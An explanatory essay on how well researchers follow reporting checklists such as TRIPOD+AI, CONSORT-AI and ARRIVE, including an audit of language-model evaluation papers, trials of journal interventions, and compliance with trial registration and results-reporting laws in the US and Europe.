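The 2015 checklist was designed mainly for regression models. Machine-learning models are harder to describe, and sometimes it is unclear even which predictors they use. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in April 2024, has 27 main items and applies to both kinds of model. Its items also cover fairness between groups of patients, access to data and code, and patient involvement in the research. Its developers had announced the project five years earlier, in April 2019, and machine-learning papers multiplied in the meantime.

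*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, February 2026) scored the reporting in 53 papers that developed a model to predict how COVID-19 patients would fare and then tested it on outside data. The mean score was 34%. The 31 studies with conventional models averaged 38%, and the 22 with machine learning averaged 28%. The 95% interval for the gap was 4 to 15 points.

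However, Partheniadis and colleagues scored the conventional studies on TRIPOD and the machine-learning studies on TRIPOD+AI, which is longer and in places stricter. Almost all the conventional studies (30 of 31) met the item on interpreting the results, and none of the 22 machine-learning studies did. A more likely reason than different writing habits is that the new version of the item also includes a discussion of fairness. Similarly, only five of the 22 met the item on the source of the data, while 98% of the studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues scored had met the 2015 version. Partheniadis and colleagues advise caution about the overall comparison.

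All 53 studies came out before TRIPOD+AI existed. The 28% is therefore a baseline for the new checklist, as the 44% was for the old one, and is not evidence that authors ignored TRIPOD+AI.

The first before-and-after test, *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025), scored 214 orthopaedic surgery abstracts from the 18 months before the checklist appeared and 308 from the 18 months after. Nearly all named a performance measure in both periods. The share that gave both the number of patients and the number of outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, which could be chance. The share that gave a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty went from 19% to 17%. Three later abstracts gave a registration number, compared with one earlier abstract. One person scored the abstracts without looking at the full papers, and many of the later studies must have been finished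 before the checklist appeared. The results are consistent with TRIPOD+AI having had no effect so far, but the study could not have detected a small one.

### An extension with an older parent

Trials of medical AI tools have followed their reporting checklist much more closely. That checklist, CONSORT-AI, appeared in September 2020 and adds 14 items to the 37 in CONSORT 2010. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, scored 65 trials of such tools, including software that flags suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. The median trial met 90% of all items and 86% of the new ones.

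The scoring was generous because it counted items that did not apply as met. More importantly, the high scores probably come mostly from habits older than CONSORT-AI. Forty-one of the 65 trials mentioned no reporting guideline, and their median score was still 84%. People who run trials had heard about CONSORT for more than twenty years, and they already registered their studies and wrote protocols. Many people who build prediction models come from fields without those habits.

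The new items that trialists did neglect are specific to software. Only 20% stated which version of the algorithm they had tested, and 42% explained whether and how others could access the tool or its code. Developers update their products, so a hospital that buys a tool after reading a good trial result may get a different version from the one tested.

### Papers that test language models

The same problem is more severe in papers that test large language models. A model's performance depends on its version and settings. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and some can use tools such as web search. A paper that tests a model with these features switched off may find that it fails at a task it would otherwise manage.

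Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used a language model to select the papers and found 18,574, of which 4,766 had a readable full text. They then checked whether papers disclosed six settings, including prompt style, reasoning mode and tool use, and counted a setting only if the model under test offered it. They could establish which settings applied for 3,052 papers, and 36 of those (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied.

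This figure is the share of papers with a perfect score, so it is not comparable with a median of 39% on TRIPOD. A paper with an even chance of reporting each of six settings would report all six only 1.6% of the time. No study scored by Heus and colleagues or by Andaur Navarro and colleagues was perfect either. The rates for single settings are more informative. About 72% of papers described the style of prompt. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% stated whether it was on. Of the papers on models that could use tools, only 6% disclosed whether the model had access to them.

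These omissions matter more because authors generalise. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole rather than the model tested, which is often old. In 2025, about 9% of the papers still tested nothing better than GPT-3.5 or an older model.

The share of papers with full disclosure rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026. It was 2.4% in coding and zero among the 705 education papers in the audit. The date of the test appeared in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers, perhaps because medical researchers are used to reporting when a study took place.

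The audit's software could read the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and these leaned towards medicine and education. A language model extracted the data and will have made some mistakes. The 1.2% is also another baseline, because there was no general checklist for such papers to follow. Gringras and Salahshoor propose one, VERSIO-AI, in the same work, and estimate that its three core items would take most authors about two sentences to report.

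Reporting is better in more selective journals, but uneven. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in the top tenth of journals. Of these papers, 97% named the model's version, but only 49% gave the exact prompt and 6% stated whether the model had access to the web.

### Required and recommended checklists

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and one of the largest, NeurIPS, has had a paper checklist since 2021. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about topics such as limitations, code and experimental settings, and briefly justify each answer. The organisers reject papers without the checklist, but they do not reject a paper merely because its authors answer "no" and explain why.

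So the rule ensures that authors complete the form, but the paper itself may still be incomplete. Even so, if authors answer honestly, readers learn more from a "no" with a reason than from an unexplained gap.

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, encourages them to describe each model on a web page called a model card, but they can leave most of it blank. These cards are usually much shorter than the system cards of the large companies. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were least likely to complete those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. As with TRIPOD, the parts that would help an outsider judge the model are among the least complete.

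NeurIPS and Hugging Face differ in too many ways for this contrast to show what a requirement achieves. Medical journals offer a closer comparison. In the AI trials that Martindale and colleagues scored, the median score was 92% in journals that required CONSORT 2010 and 82% in the others, though the stricter journals may also have attracted better trials. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues found no difference between journals that required a completed TRIPOD checklist and journals that did not. But they used the journals' rules at the time they wrote their paper, and some of those rules may not have applied when the articles came out in 2016 and 2017. On this evidence, a submission requirement may raise scores by anywhere from zero to about ten percentage points.

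Most new checklists get even less support. By May 2023, almost three years after CONSORT-AI appeared, three of the 52 journals that had published the AI trials recommended or required it. Only four of the 53 COVID-19 studies appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD.

A new reporting checklist for AI will therefore probably have very little effect in its first two or three years. If nobody enforces it and its field has no tradition of full reporting, strict scorers will probably find that the typical document meets 30% to 45% of its items. Publishing the checklist will raise that by a few points at most. Averages nearer 90% are plausible only where the checklist extends a standard that people already follow. Documents will probably omit the results that outsiders need to check a claim more often than they omit general description. The checklists for companies' own system cards, such as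 STREAM, are younger than any of the medical ones.

The speed of AI development makes this harder. Reasoning modes arrived in late 2024, so a checklist finished that summer would have left out a setting readers now need to know. If drafting took as long as it did for TRIPOD+AI, a checklist begun in 2024 would appear in 2029. Developers of AI standards will have to work faster or revise more often, and each revision lowers the scores of documents that met the previous version, as the COVID-19 comparison showed.

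## Why authors skip checklists, and experiments on getting them to comply

*What Affects Authors' and Editors' Use of Reporting Guidelines?* (Fuller, Pearson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 56 authors and 43 journal editors in health research. About four in five authors and nearly three quarters of editors said missing information was common in papers, and even larger shares said it was a problem for readers. Yet people who hold this opinion still write papers that meet less than half of a checklist.

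*What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) collected researchers' own explanations from 18 studies, covering 12 guidelines, that used interviews, focus groups or written comments. Some studies contributed little more than answers to one open question at the end of a survey. Harwood and colleagues did not rank the reasons by how often they came up, since that depends on what each study asked. They put much of the blame on the guidelines. This is somewhat more convincing because eight of the nine reviewers work with the EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines.

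### The reasons authors give

Some authors don't know which guideline to use, or that one exists. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 51 of the 56 authors had never heard of the EQUATOR Network, though most knew CONSORT. But *Open science practices among authors published in complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine* reports that 58% of surveyed authors said they had used and cited a checklist. The most common obstacle, not knowing where to find the right guideline, affected only 15%, and 48% saw none of the listed obstacles as a problem. The 58% is hard to reconcile with audits of published papers, such as one in which only five of 152 machine-learning studies mentioned TRIPOD. Authors who answer a survey about open science are probably more careful than most, and some may remember their papers as better than they were.

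Other authors know the checklist but misread it. Harwood and colleagues quote a researcher who complained that STROBE, the checklist for observational studies, did too little to encourage proper data analysis, though that is not its purpose. A user of SQUIRE, the checklist for healthcare improvement projects, realised only on rereading it that he did not have to include every item. In another SQUIRE study, authors said they had fully used an item, but their drafts showed that they had often understood it differently from its developers. A form that authors fill in themselves will contain the same misreadings.

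Timing also matters. Researchers who consulted a guideline while planning a study tended to describe using it as a habit, while those who encountered it as a form to complete at submission used words like "arduous". By submission, the co-authors have agreed on the text, and the easiest way to finish the form is to find a page number that roughly fits each item.

Word limits are a common complaint. One author thought it unrealistic to fit every suggestion into a 6,000-word manuscript, and others said that peer reviewers or editors had made them cut text they had added to follow a guideline. But word limits can't explain gaps that would take few words to fill, such as the one on allocation concealment. It is also unclear how much the time involved puts authors off. Many of the researchers in Harwood and colleagues' review complained about it, while those who answered Fuller and colleagues mostly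 disagreed that guidelines take too long. Fuller's respondents were senior researchers, and only a third of those invited replied. Several people in both studies said that a guideline is hard to use at first but gets easier.

An author may also leave an item out because the team never took the step. One author wrote beside an item that it was "a good idea, but I did not do this." Others feared that a checklist with gaps would make their study look bad, and one warned that an item worded as if everyone had taken the step could push people into misleading answers. CONSORT 2010 avoided that wording for blinding by starting the item with "If done". A team that did not blind anyone could say so and still meet the item, but saying so would give a reviewer a reason to reject the paper.

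Finally, many authors expect nobody to check. A researcher quoted by Harwood and colleagues had never seen an editor or reviewer challenge a claim to have met every STROBE item, and so considered the form busywork. An author interviewed by Fuller and colleagues was more likely to use CONSORT when submitting to a prestigious journal, where "I would only get one crack at it."

Authors who expect no one to check their checklists are often right. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?*, a survey of 116 health journals, found instructions to reviewers for 41 of them, and fewer than half of those mentioned a guideline. In *A survey exploring biomedical editors’ perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence*, Blanco, Hren and colleagues (2019) heard from editors at 19 journals, most of which had been approached because of an interest in the subject. Eleven journals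 asked authors for a completed checklist with page numbers. Four of those told reviewers to use it, and one had a trained editor check the paper against it.

Journals can fix some of these problems more easily than others. If authors have overlooked or misunderstood an item, an editor can ask them for the missing sentence. If they never concealed the treatment assignments, the editor can at most get them to admit it. Harwood and colleagues call it short-sighted to rely on enforcement alone, partly because a confusing guideline is hard to enforce, and they want developers to test their guidelines on users first. Interviews can't show how many authors would comply if asked properly, so journals have to try asking them to find out.

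### What researchers have tried

*Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (Blanco, Altman and colleagues, 2019) searched for methods of improving adherence that had been tried or proposed up to March 2017. It found 31, ranging from lessons in graduate school to public criticism of papers after publication. Researchers had evaluated 11 of them in 90 publications, of which 86 were observational and only four were randomised trials. Nobody had tested training, or anything done at the grant or protocol stage, which is when authors say that guidelines help them most.

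Two of the four trials tested online tools. COBWEB helps authors while they write by breaking each CONSORT item into bullet points with examples, and its trial found a large improvement. WebCONSORT gave authors a tailored list of items when they revised a paper for a journal that endorsed CONSORT but did little to apply it. It had no significant effect. The better result for the tool used earlier fits what authors say. But the WebCONSORT trial also had a screening problem, as 39% of the manuscripts that editorial staff had classed as randomised trials were something else. Blanco and colleagues found no sign that journals had since adopted the methods that worked.

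### Requiring a form

The largest experiment came later, in animal research. ARRIVE, published in 2010, is a checklist of 20 items, divided into 38 subitems, for studies on live animals. Many journals endorse it, with little visible effect. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) examined 250 papers from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen included a claim to have followed ARRIVE, but none of those came close to meeting all of it. Three papers came with a completed checklist, and the answers did not always match the text.

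*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether asking authors to fill in a checklist gets them to follow it. The trial, called IICARus, randomly assigned 1,689 animal studies submitted to *PLOS ONE* between March and June 2015 to the usual process or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. An email told authors in the second group that their paper could not go forward without the checklist, and asked them to give the page where they had addressed each item. Neither the authors nor the reviewers knew about the experiment. The journal eventually accepted 672 of the papers, and two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one on about 100 detailed questions.

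No paper in either group met the whole checklist. The median paper met 36.8% of the applicable subitems under the usual process and 39.5% with the form, a difference of about one subitem in 38. Only one subitem improved significantly. The share of papers that properly described the animals' living conditions, such as food, water and hours of light, rose from 52% to 74%.

That one improvement fits the reasons above, because any laboratory can look up its feeding routine after the experiment. The share of papers stating whether the person who measured the results knew which animals had received which treatment stayed at 19%. The share stating whether the team had assigned animals at random rose from 29% to 42%, though Hair and colleagues did not formally test that difference.

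The form seems to have produced a small general gain of two or three percentage points. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a subitem, and corrected strictly for testing 38 subitems, so it could have missed a gain this small. Of the 38 subitems, 29 scored higher in the checklist group, six scored lower and three were level. This is weaker evidence than 29 heads in 35 coin tosses, because subitems in the same paper tend to be met or missed together.

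The requirement was also weaker than the email suggested. Authors who ignored the request got one reminder, after which the journal sent their paper on anyway. Of the 332 accepted papers in that group, 301 came with a form, and results for those papers alone were much the same. More importantly, nobody compared the completed forms with the manuscripts at any stage. IICARus therefore tested what most journals with a checklist requirement do.

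### Adding a reviewer

Journals could ask peer reviewers to do the comparing. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tried this at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. They randomly divided 129 manuscripts into four groups. In one, the two usual reviewers received a checklist and a letter suggesting they use it. In another, the journal added a third reviewer trained in statistics. A third group got both, and the last got neither.

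Assessors then scored 115 of the papers before and after review on 36 quality questions, for a total of 36 to 180 points. Suggesting a checklist raised the score by 0.9 points (95% interval −0.3 to 2.1), and adding the statistician raised it by 5.5 points (4.3 to 6.7). Even the larger gain is modest, since moving one question from the worst mark to the best adds four points. Nobody asked the reviewers whether they had opened the checklist, so it is unknown whether they did.

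The same group then ran a second trial at the journal, with an extra reviewer assigned to apply the guidelines (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*). A 2011 note from the European Association of Science Editors, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality*, calls the improvement in manuscripts moderate. The scoping review by Blanco and colleagues calls it slight and not statistically significant.

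*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled the two trials' comparisons of reviewers with and without a checklist, covering 152 manuscripts. The gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.61, so the effect could be anything from slight harm to a worthwhile benefit. In the second trial, authors acted more readily on the ordinary reviewers' suggestions than on the guideline reviewer's. The researchers' explanation was that authors find it hard to meet high standards late in a project if they did not consider them earlier.

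In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with some training and an online CONSORT tool identified poorly reported items in about 120 trial papers more accurately than the journals' own process had. The study did not test whether their reviews would have improved the published papers.

### Checking the paper and writing back

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested a more intensive approach at *BMJ Open*, a large general medical journal. They chose eight CONSORT items that matter for judging bias, including allocation concealment and blinding. For each of 12 randomly chosen trial manuscripts, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well compared the paper with the checklist its authors had submitted, then wrote specific requests that went out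 with the reviewers' comments. If a paper said only "double-blind", the student asked who had been blinded and supplied a model sentence. Another 12 manuscripts went through normal peer review.

The checked papers ended up adequately reporting an average of 7.0 of the eight items, against 5.7 for the others. After adjustment for each paper's starting score, the gain was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine checked papers that came back revised had all eight items. Only one paper in the comparison group did, and it already had all eight when it was submitted.

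Six of the 24 papers, three in each group, have no revised version because the journal rejected them. Blanco and colleagues scored these as eight minus the starting score, so that rejecting a badly reported paper counted as a success for the journal. The rule is odd, but leaving the six papers out still gives a gain of 1.75. The effect disappears only if the three rejected papers in the comparison group would have become perfect and the three in the checked group would not have improved at all, which is very unlikely.

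This was a small trial with one enthusiastic checker, who was also its lead investigator, although the two people who scored the papers did not know which ones he had checked. It measured the same eight items he had asked for, while the Spanish trials scored manuscript quality in general, so some of the difference between their results comes from what they measured. The participants had also already submitted a CONSORT form, so they were among the more willing authors. Even so, the contrast with IICARus is large. Authors filled in a form in both experiments, but only the *BMJ Open* trial had someone read it and reply. Allocation concealment was among the items with the largest differences in favour of the checked papers.

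### Holding papers back

Authors at *BMJ Open* could in principle have ignored the student's requests, but those at the *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics* had less choice. According to Blanco and colleagues' scoping review, an associate editor there compared each trial report with CONSORT and asked the authors for changes, repeating this until satisfied that the paper could move to the next stage. When Pandis and colleagues evaluated the policy, 33 of 37 items had reached perfect compliance.

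No other result in this literature comes close to that. But the study covered only one journal, whose editors cared a great deal about reporting, and it had no random assignment, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Still, the journal's abstracts later far outdid those of *The Angle Orthodontist* at reporting funders and registration numbers, which is some reason to think the editors' demands had an effect.

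Hopewell and colleagues studied a lighter version, in which editors emailed authors asking them to revise their abstracts to fit CONSORT's extension for abstracts. They followed five leading general medical journals from 2006 to 2009 and compared the trend before and after the extension appeared. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as a rise in the average number of items per abstract. An average across all five journals can't alone separate the effect of the emails from that of the new guideline.

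Ten *Nature* journals adopted a checklist for laboratory and animal research, which authors had to complete when they first revised a paper. According to Hair and colleagues, two evaluations found significantly better reporting afterwards than in comparison journals. They suggest that this policy worked when their own did not because it applied across the whole organisation and editors were heavily involved. Timing may also have helped, since authors invited to revise a paper for a *Nature* journal will do a great deal to get it published. The evaluations looked back at published papers, though, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.

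The Danish papers allow a cruder comparison. Of those from 2018, 7% claimed to follow ARRIVE and 97% stated that the work complied with the law on animal experiments. Kousholt and colleagues conclude that researchers comply whenever journals enforce a statement by default. That goes a little far, because a sentence about a permit is much easier to write than an account of an experiment, and Danish researchers need the permit anyway.

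### Evidence and cost

The table lists the main options by strength of evidence, strongest first, not by how well each one works.

| What the journal does | Best evidence | Effect | Cost to the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a form that nobody checks | Randomised trial by Hair and colleagues, 672 papers | About one more subitem in 38 | About three more days in the editorial office |
| Gives reviewers a checklist or adds a reviewer to apply one | Two randomised trials by Cobo's group, 152 papers | Slight gain or none | Up to one more unpaid reviewer per paper |
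| Has a trained person check and write back | Randomised trial by Blanco and colleagues, 24 papers | 1.4 more items out of 8 | 87 minutes of skilled work per paper |
| Recommends the guideline | Many observational comparisons | Small and uncertain | Almost nothing |
| Holds the paper until it is complete | Before-and-after study of one journal | 33 of 37 items perfect | Repeated checks, delay, perhaps lost papers |

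The most impressive result has the weakest support. I still expect holding papers back to work at least as well as checking them, because it adds a consequence to the same check. How much better it works is unknown.

To recommend a guideline, a journal only has to add a line to its instructions to authors and keep it current. Dozens of observational studies of such policies have the same confounding as in the Cochrane review of CONSORT, and small ones can even misleadingly suggest that recommending a guideline worsens reporting. *Using the STROBE statement to assess reporting in blindness prevalence surveys* gives average scores of 53% for eight papers in journals that recommended STROBE, 61% for 64 papers in journals that did not mention it, and 68% for ten papers in *PLOS ONE*, the only journal that required it.

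In IICARus, the median paper spent nine days in the editorial office when a form was required and six when it was not, including time spent waiting for authors. The form also made more work for authors, and Hair and colleagues judged the gain too small to justify the burden.

Adding reviewers costs a journal little money, but reviewers are unpaid volunteers and hard to find. The editors who answered Blanco and colleagues' survey did not want reviewers checking forms. They worried that reviewers who did so would have less to say about whether a study was new or important.

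The time needed for proper checks depends on how many papers a journal handles. During the trial at *BMJ Open*, 62 trial reports arrived in about five months and 28 went out to reviewers. At 87 minutes each, checking all 28 would have taken about 41 hours, or roughly two hours a week. *PLOS ONE* was publishing some 5,000 animal studies a year at the time of IICARus. The same check on all of them would take about 7,250 hours, the work of around four full-time staff, and that covers only eight items and only accepted papers. Editors also mentioned training, delays, and borderline cases that an assistant would have to refer to someone more senior. To reduce the work, they suggested checking only papers that go to review and concentrating on a few core items, which is close to what Blanco and colleagues then did.

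The 87-minute figure dates from 2018 and 2019, when four journals were still testing StatReviewer, the main software for this job. Gringras and Salahshoor have since used a language model to extract details from thousands of papers, so reading probably no longer takes the most time. Someone still has to settle the doubtful cases and deal with authors who disagree.

A journal that refuses incomplete papers takes on all of these burdens and may also lose authors to a less demanding competitor. Fuller and colleagues argue that influential journals have little to fear because people badly want to publish in them, but they also list the effect of a mandatory policy on submissions as a question for future research. In the *BMJ Open* trial, every author invited to revise returned the paper on time, despite the extra requests. A journal that authors regard as one of many might not get every revision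 back on time.

Editors know roughly how these options compare. In the survey, which 24 of the 99 invited editors completed, they rated nine interventions for ease and likely effect. They rated a check by a trained editor as likely to be the most effective, but among the hardest to carry out. They rated asking authors for a form with page numbers as the easiest, and most of their journals did this.

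## Trial registration and results reporting under journal rules and law

The orthodontic journal that held papers back until they met CONSORT was one journal with unusually determined editors. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals agreed on a simpler condition, that they would not consider any trial report unless the researchers had entered the trial in a public registry.

A registry entry describes what a trial will test and which outcomes the team will measure. If the team files it before enrolling anyone, outsiders can later see that the trial took place, even if no paper appears, and can compare the outcomes in any paper that is published with those the team planned.

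### The 2005 registration rule

US law already required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to register those that tested experimental treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. The National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov for this purpose in 2000. But by May 2005, universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered only 273 trials of treatments there.

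The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) set the journals' rule, which took effect on 13 September 2005. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), who all worked at the library that runs the registry, compared its contents on 20 May and 11 October. The number of studies rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Registered trials of treatments rose from 273 to 4,825 for universities, foundations and similar bodies, and from 2,064 to 4,734 for companies.

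The journals' rule was very likely the main cause of the surge in registrations. The surge came in the weeks around the deadline, and companies registered many trials that the law did not cover. These made up 45% of the trials companies added in these months, compared with 4% of those already registered in May. Late revelations about the safety of the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had increased support for registration, but they don't explain a surge in September.

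Universities can hardly have started 4,500 trials in five months, so most of their new entries must have described trials already under way. A late entry shows that a trial exists, but not that the team chose its outcomes before seeing any data.

Other entries were vague. The ICMJE (2005) had warned that its editors would treat a registration as inadequate if it had missing fields or uninformative wording. Some companies had been entering phrases like "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials had such entries, and by October Merck had corrected all but one. GlaxoSmithKline still had uninformative entries for 21% of its trials, and Pfizer for 11%.

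The registry let companies leave blank the primary outcome, which is the main result a trial sets out to measure, such as deaths within 180 days. Of the 2,670 trials that companies added between May and October, 24% had no primary outcome entered. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239, so Novartis alone accounts for more than a third of the blanks. Both companies had the same form, so the difference is hard to attribute to effort. Zarin and colleagues suggest that companies differed in how comfortable they were with disclosure. Of the primary outcomes that the ten largest drug companies did enter, 17% were vague.

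The journals' rule got trials into the registry quickly but did much less to improve what the entries contained. It applied only to researchers who wanted to publish in a journal that enforced it. Even in 2010–2018, more than half of the trial reports that Vinkers and colleagues surveyed gave no registration number.

### The US law on results

Journals can reject a paper, but that is no threat to a company that would rather not publish a disappointing trial. The US Congress addressed this in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), which requires sponsors to post a summary of results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome.

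The law covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It excludes the earliest safety trials, observational studies and tests of behavioural treatments. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law did not cover most of the 500,000 or more studies in the registry by July 2024. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

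Sponsors often missed the legal deadline for posting trial results. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2015 that sponsors had posted results within a year for 13% of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012, and for 38% by September 2013. By September 2019, sponsors had met the deadline for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials due to report under the 2017 regulations, or 41%, according to *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). The share rises to 64% when late results are included, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*.

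The rise from 13% to 41% is hard to interpret because the two studies defined the covered trials differently and the 2017 regulations made the duty clearer. DeVito and colleagues saw no improvement during the period they studied and thought lack of enforcement was the likely reason. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that both studies found companies complied more often than sponsors funded by the National Institutes of Health and other US government bodies.

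Fines can reach $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million over a year, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial*. The government can also withhold grants.

Before the FDA can fine a sponsor, it sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to fix the problem. If that fails, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and the sponsor then has 30 days before it may face a fine. The FDA sent 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices between 2021 and April 2026 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*). In mid-2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties still listed eight formal notices, with no fine for any of them.

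In March 2026 the FDA also wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and investigators about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not passed the registry's quality checks. It called this a request for voluntary compliance, although Congress had made reporting compulsory 19 years earlier. The FDA estimated that about 30% of the trials probably covered by the law had no results. That looks a little better than the 2019 figure of 36%, but the FDA did not disclose which years it examined, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

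The FDA sent more letters in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In its letter to Duchesnay, about a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents, the FDA asked the company to check its records and post the results if they were due, which is again the first step of the process.

A formal notice does seem to work on the company that gets one. The first went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. The company had ignored an earlier letter, but it posted its trial's negative results within a day of receiving the notice, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Few sponsors have reason to expect a notice, though, because the FDA's March 2026 list had nearly 400 trials for every notice the agency has sent.

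After the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA, the agency began to publish its pre-notices but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes the exchange).

People disagree about why sponsors fail to report. The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, suggested that some withhold unfavourable results on purpose. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers specialising in FDA rules, blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. Lawyers have a reason to view their clients favourably, but the low reporting rates among government-funded researchers, who usually have no product to protect, suggest that this explanation is partly right. Some sponsors do seem to avoid the rule deliberately. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*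 cites work by Jones and colleagues showing that some teams left finished trials marked as "ongoing" so that they would not have to report results.

### Why the journals' rule worked better

The two rules differ mainly in what happens by default. These journals won't consider a paper without a registration number, and an editor can check for one in seconds. A sponsor that posts no results faces no penalty unless FDA staff identify the trial, write to the sponsor, wait, write again and then decide to seek a fine. Authors also have a reason to comply because they want to be published, while the sponsor of a failed trial may want nothing from the FDA. Filling in a registry form also takes far less time than preparing a full set of results, which explains some of the gap in compliance.

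Sponsors that do want something from the FDA have behaved very differently under the same law. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examines the trials behind drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 that were subject to them. They posted results for 32 of those 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval.

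Journal publication improved too. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials without a positive result appeared, one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials is a very small sample, and a study of approved drugs leaves out the failed products whose sponsors have the least reason to report. Still, the increase from 64% to 41 out of 41 is large. The companies probably complied because they were asking the agency in charge of the rule for permission to sell a drug.

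### The European rule and public trackers

The European Commission adopted a similar rule in 2012. Sponsors must post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of a trial's end, except for most phase I trials, and they had until 21 December 2016 to clear any backlog. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found results for about half of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, and universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors for 11%.

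Goldacre and DeVito's team also ranked sponsors by name and published the ranking on a website that updates as the register changes. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* does the same for the US law. It lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days overdue, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. The institute, part of the University of Oxford, was still updating the site weekly in November 2026. It says it does this because the FDA does not track compliance publicly.

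In Britain, a parliamentary committee also wrote to universities about their missing results. Many European universities and hospitals then began to clear their backlogs on the EU register. The rankings, letters and campaigning overlapped, so the effort cannot be credited to any one of them.

Universities may also have improved reporting only where the EU rule applied, a concern raised in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The rule covers a small minority of their trials. It usually excludes trials of surgery, psychotherapy or exercise, which universities were not yet reporting to the standard that the World Health Organization recommends. If the improvement was limited in this way, the sponsors responded to what the ranking counted. Broader scoring is possible. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical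 Centers* describes a public dashboard that rates university medical centres on seven practices, most of which no law requires.

A tracker relies on the register's data, so it cannot identify results as due if the sponsor never marks the trial as finished. In Europe, national regulators are also responsible for some of the register's data. Earlier work had suggested that the register's quality might be poor, so DeVito and Goldacre (2022) investigated how complete the regulators' data were in *Trends and variation in data quality and availability on the European Union*.

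Reporting in Europe is still patchy. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, of the trials that finished in France in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector trials had results in registries within three years, although sponsors can be fined for missing the EU's one-year deadline. Paris's public hospital group has promised to post all its results by 2028. The European Medicines Agency began to enforce the rules in 2026, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026), so any effect on reporting rates is not yet visible.

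### Checking outcomes at five leading journals

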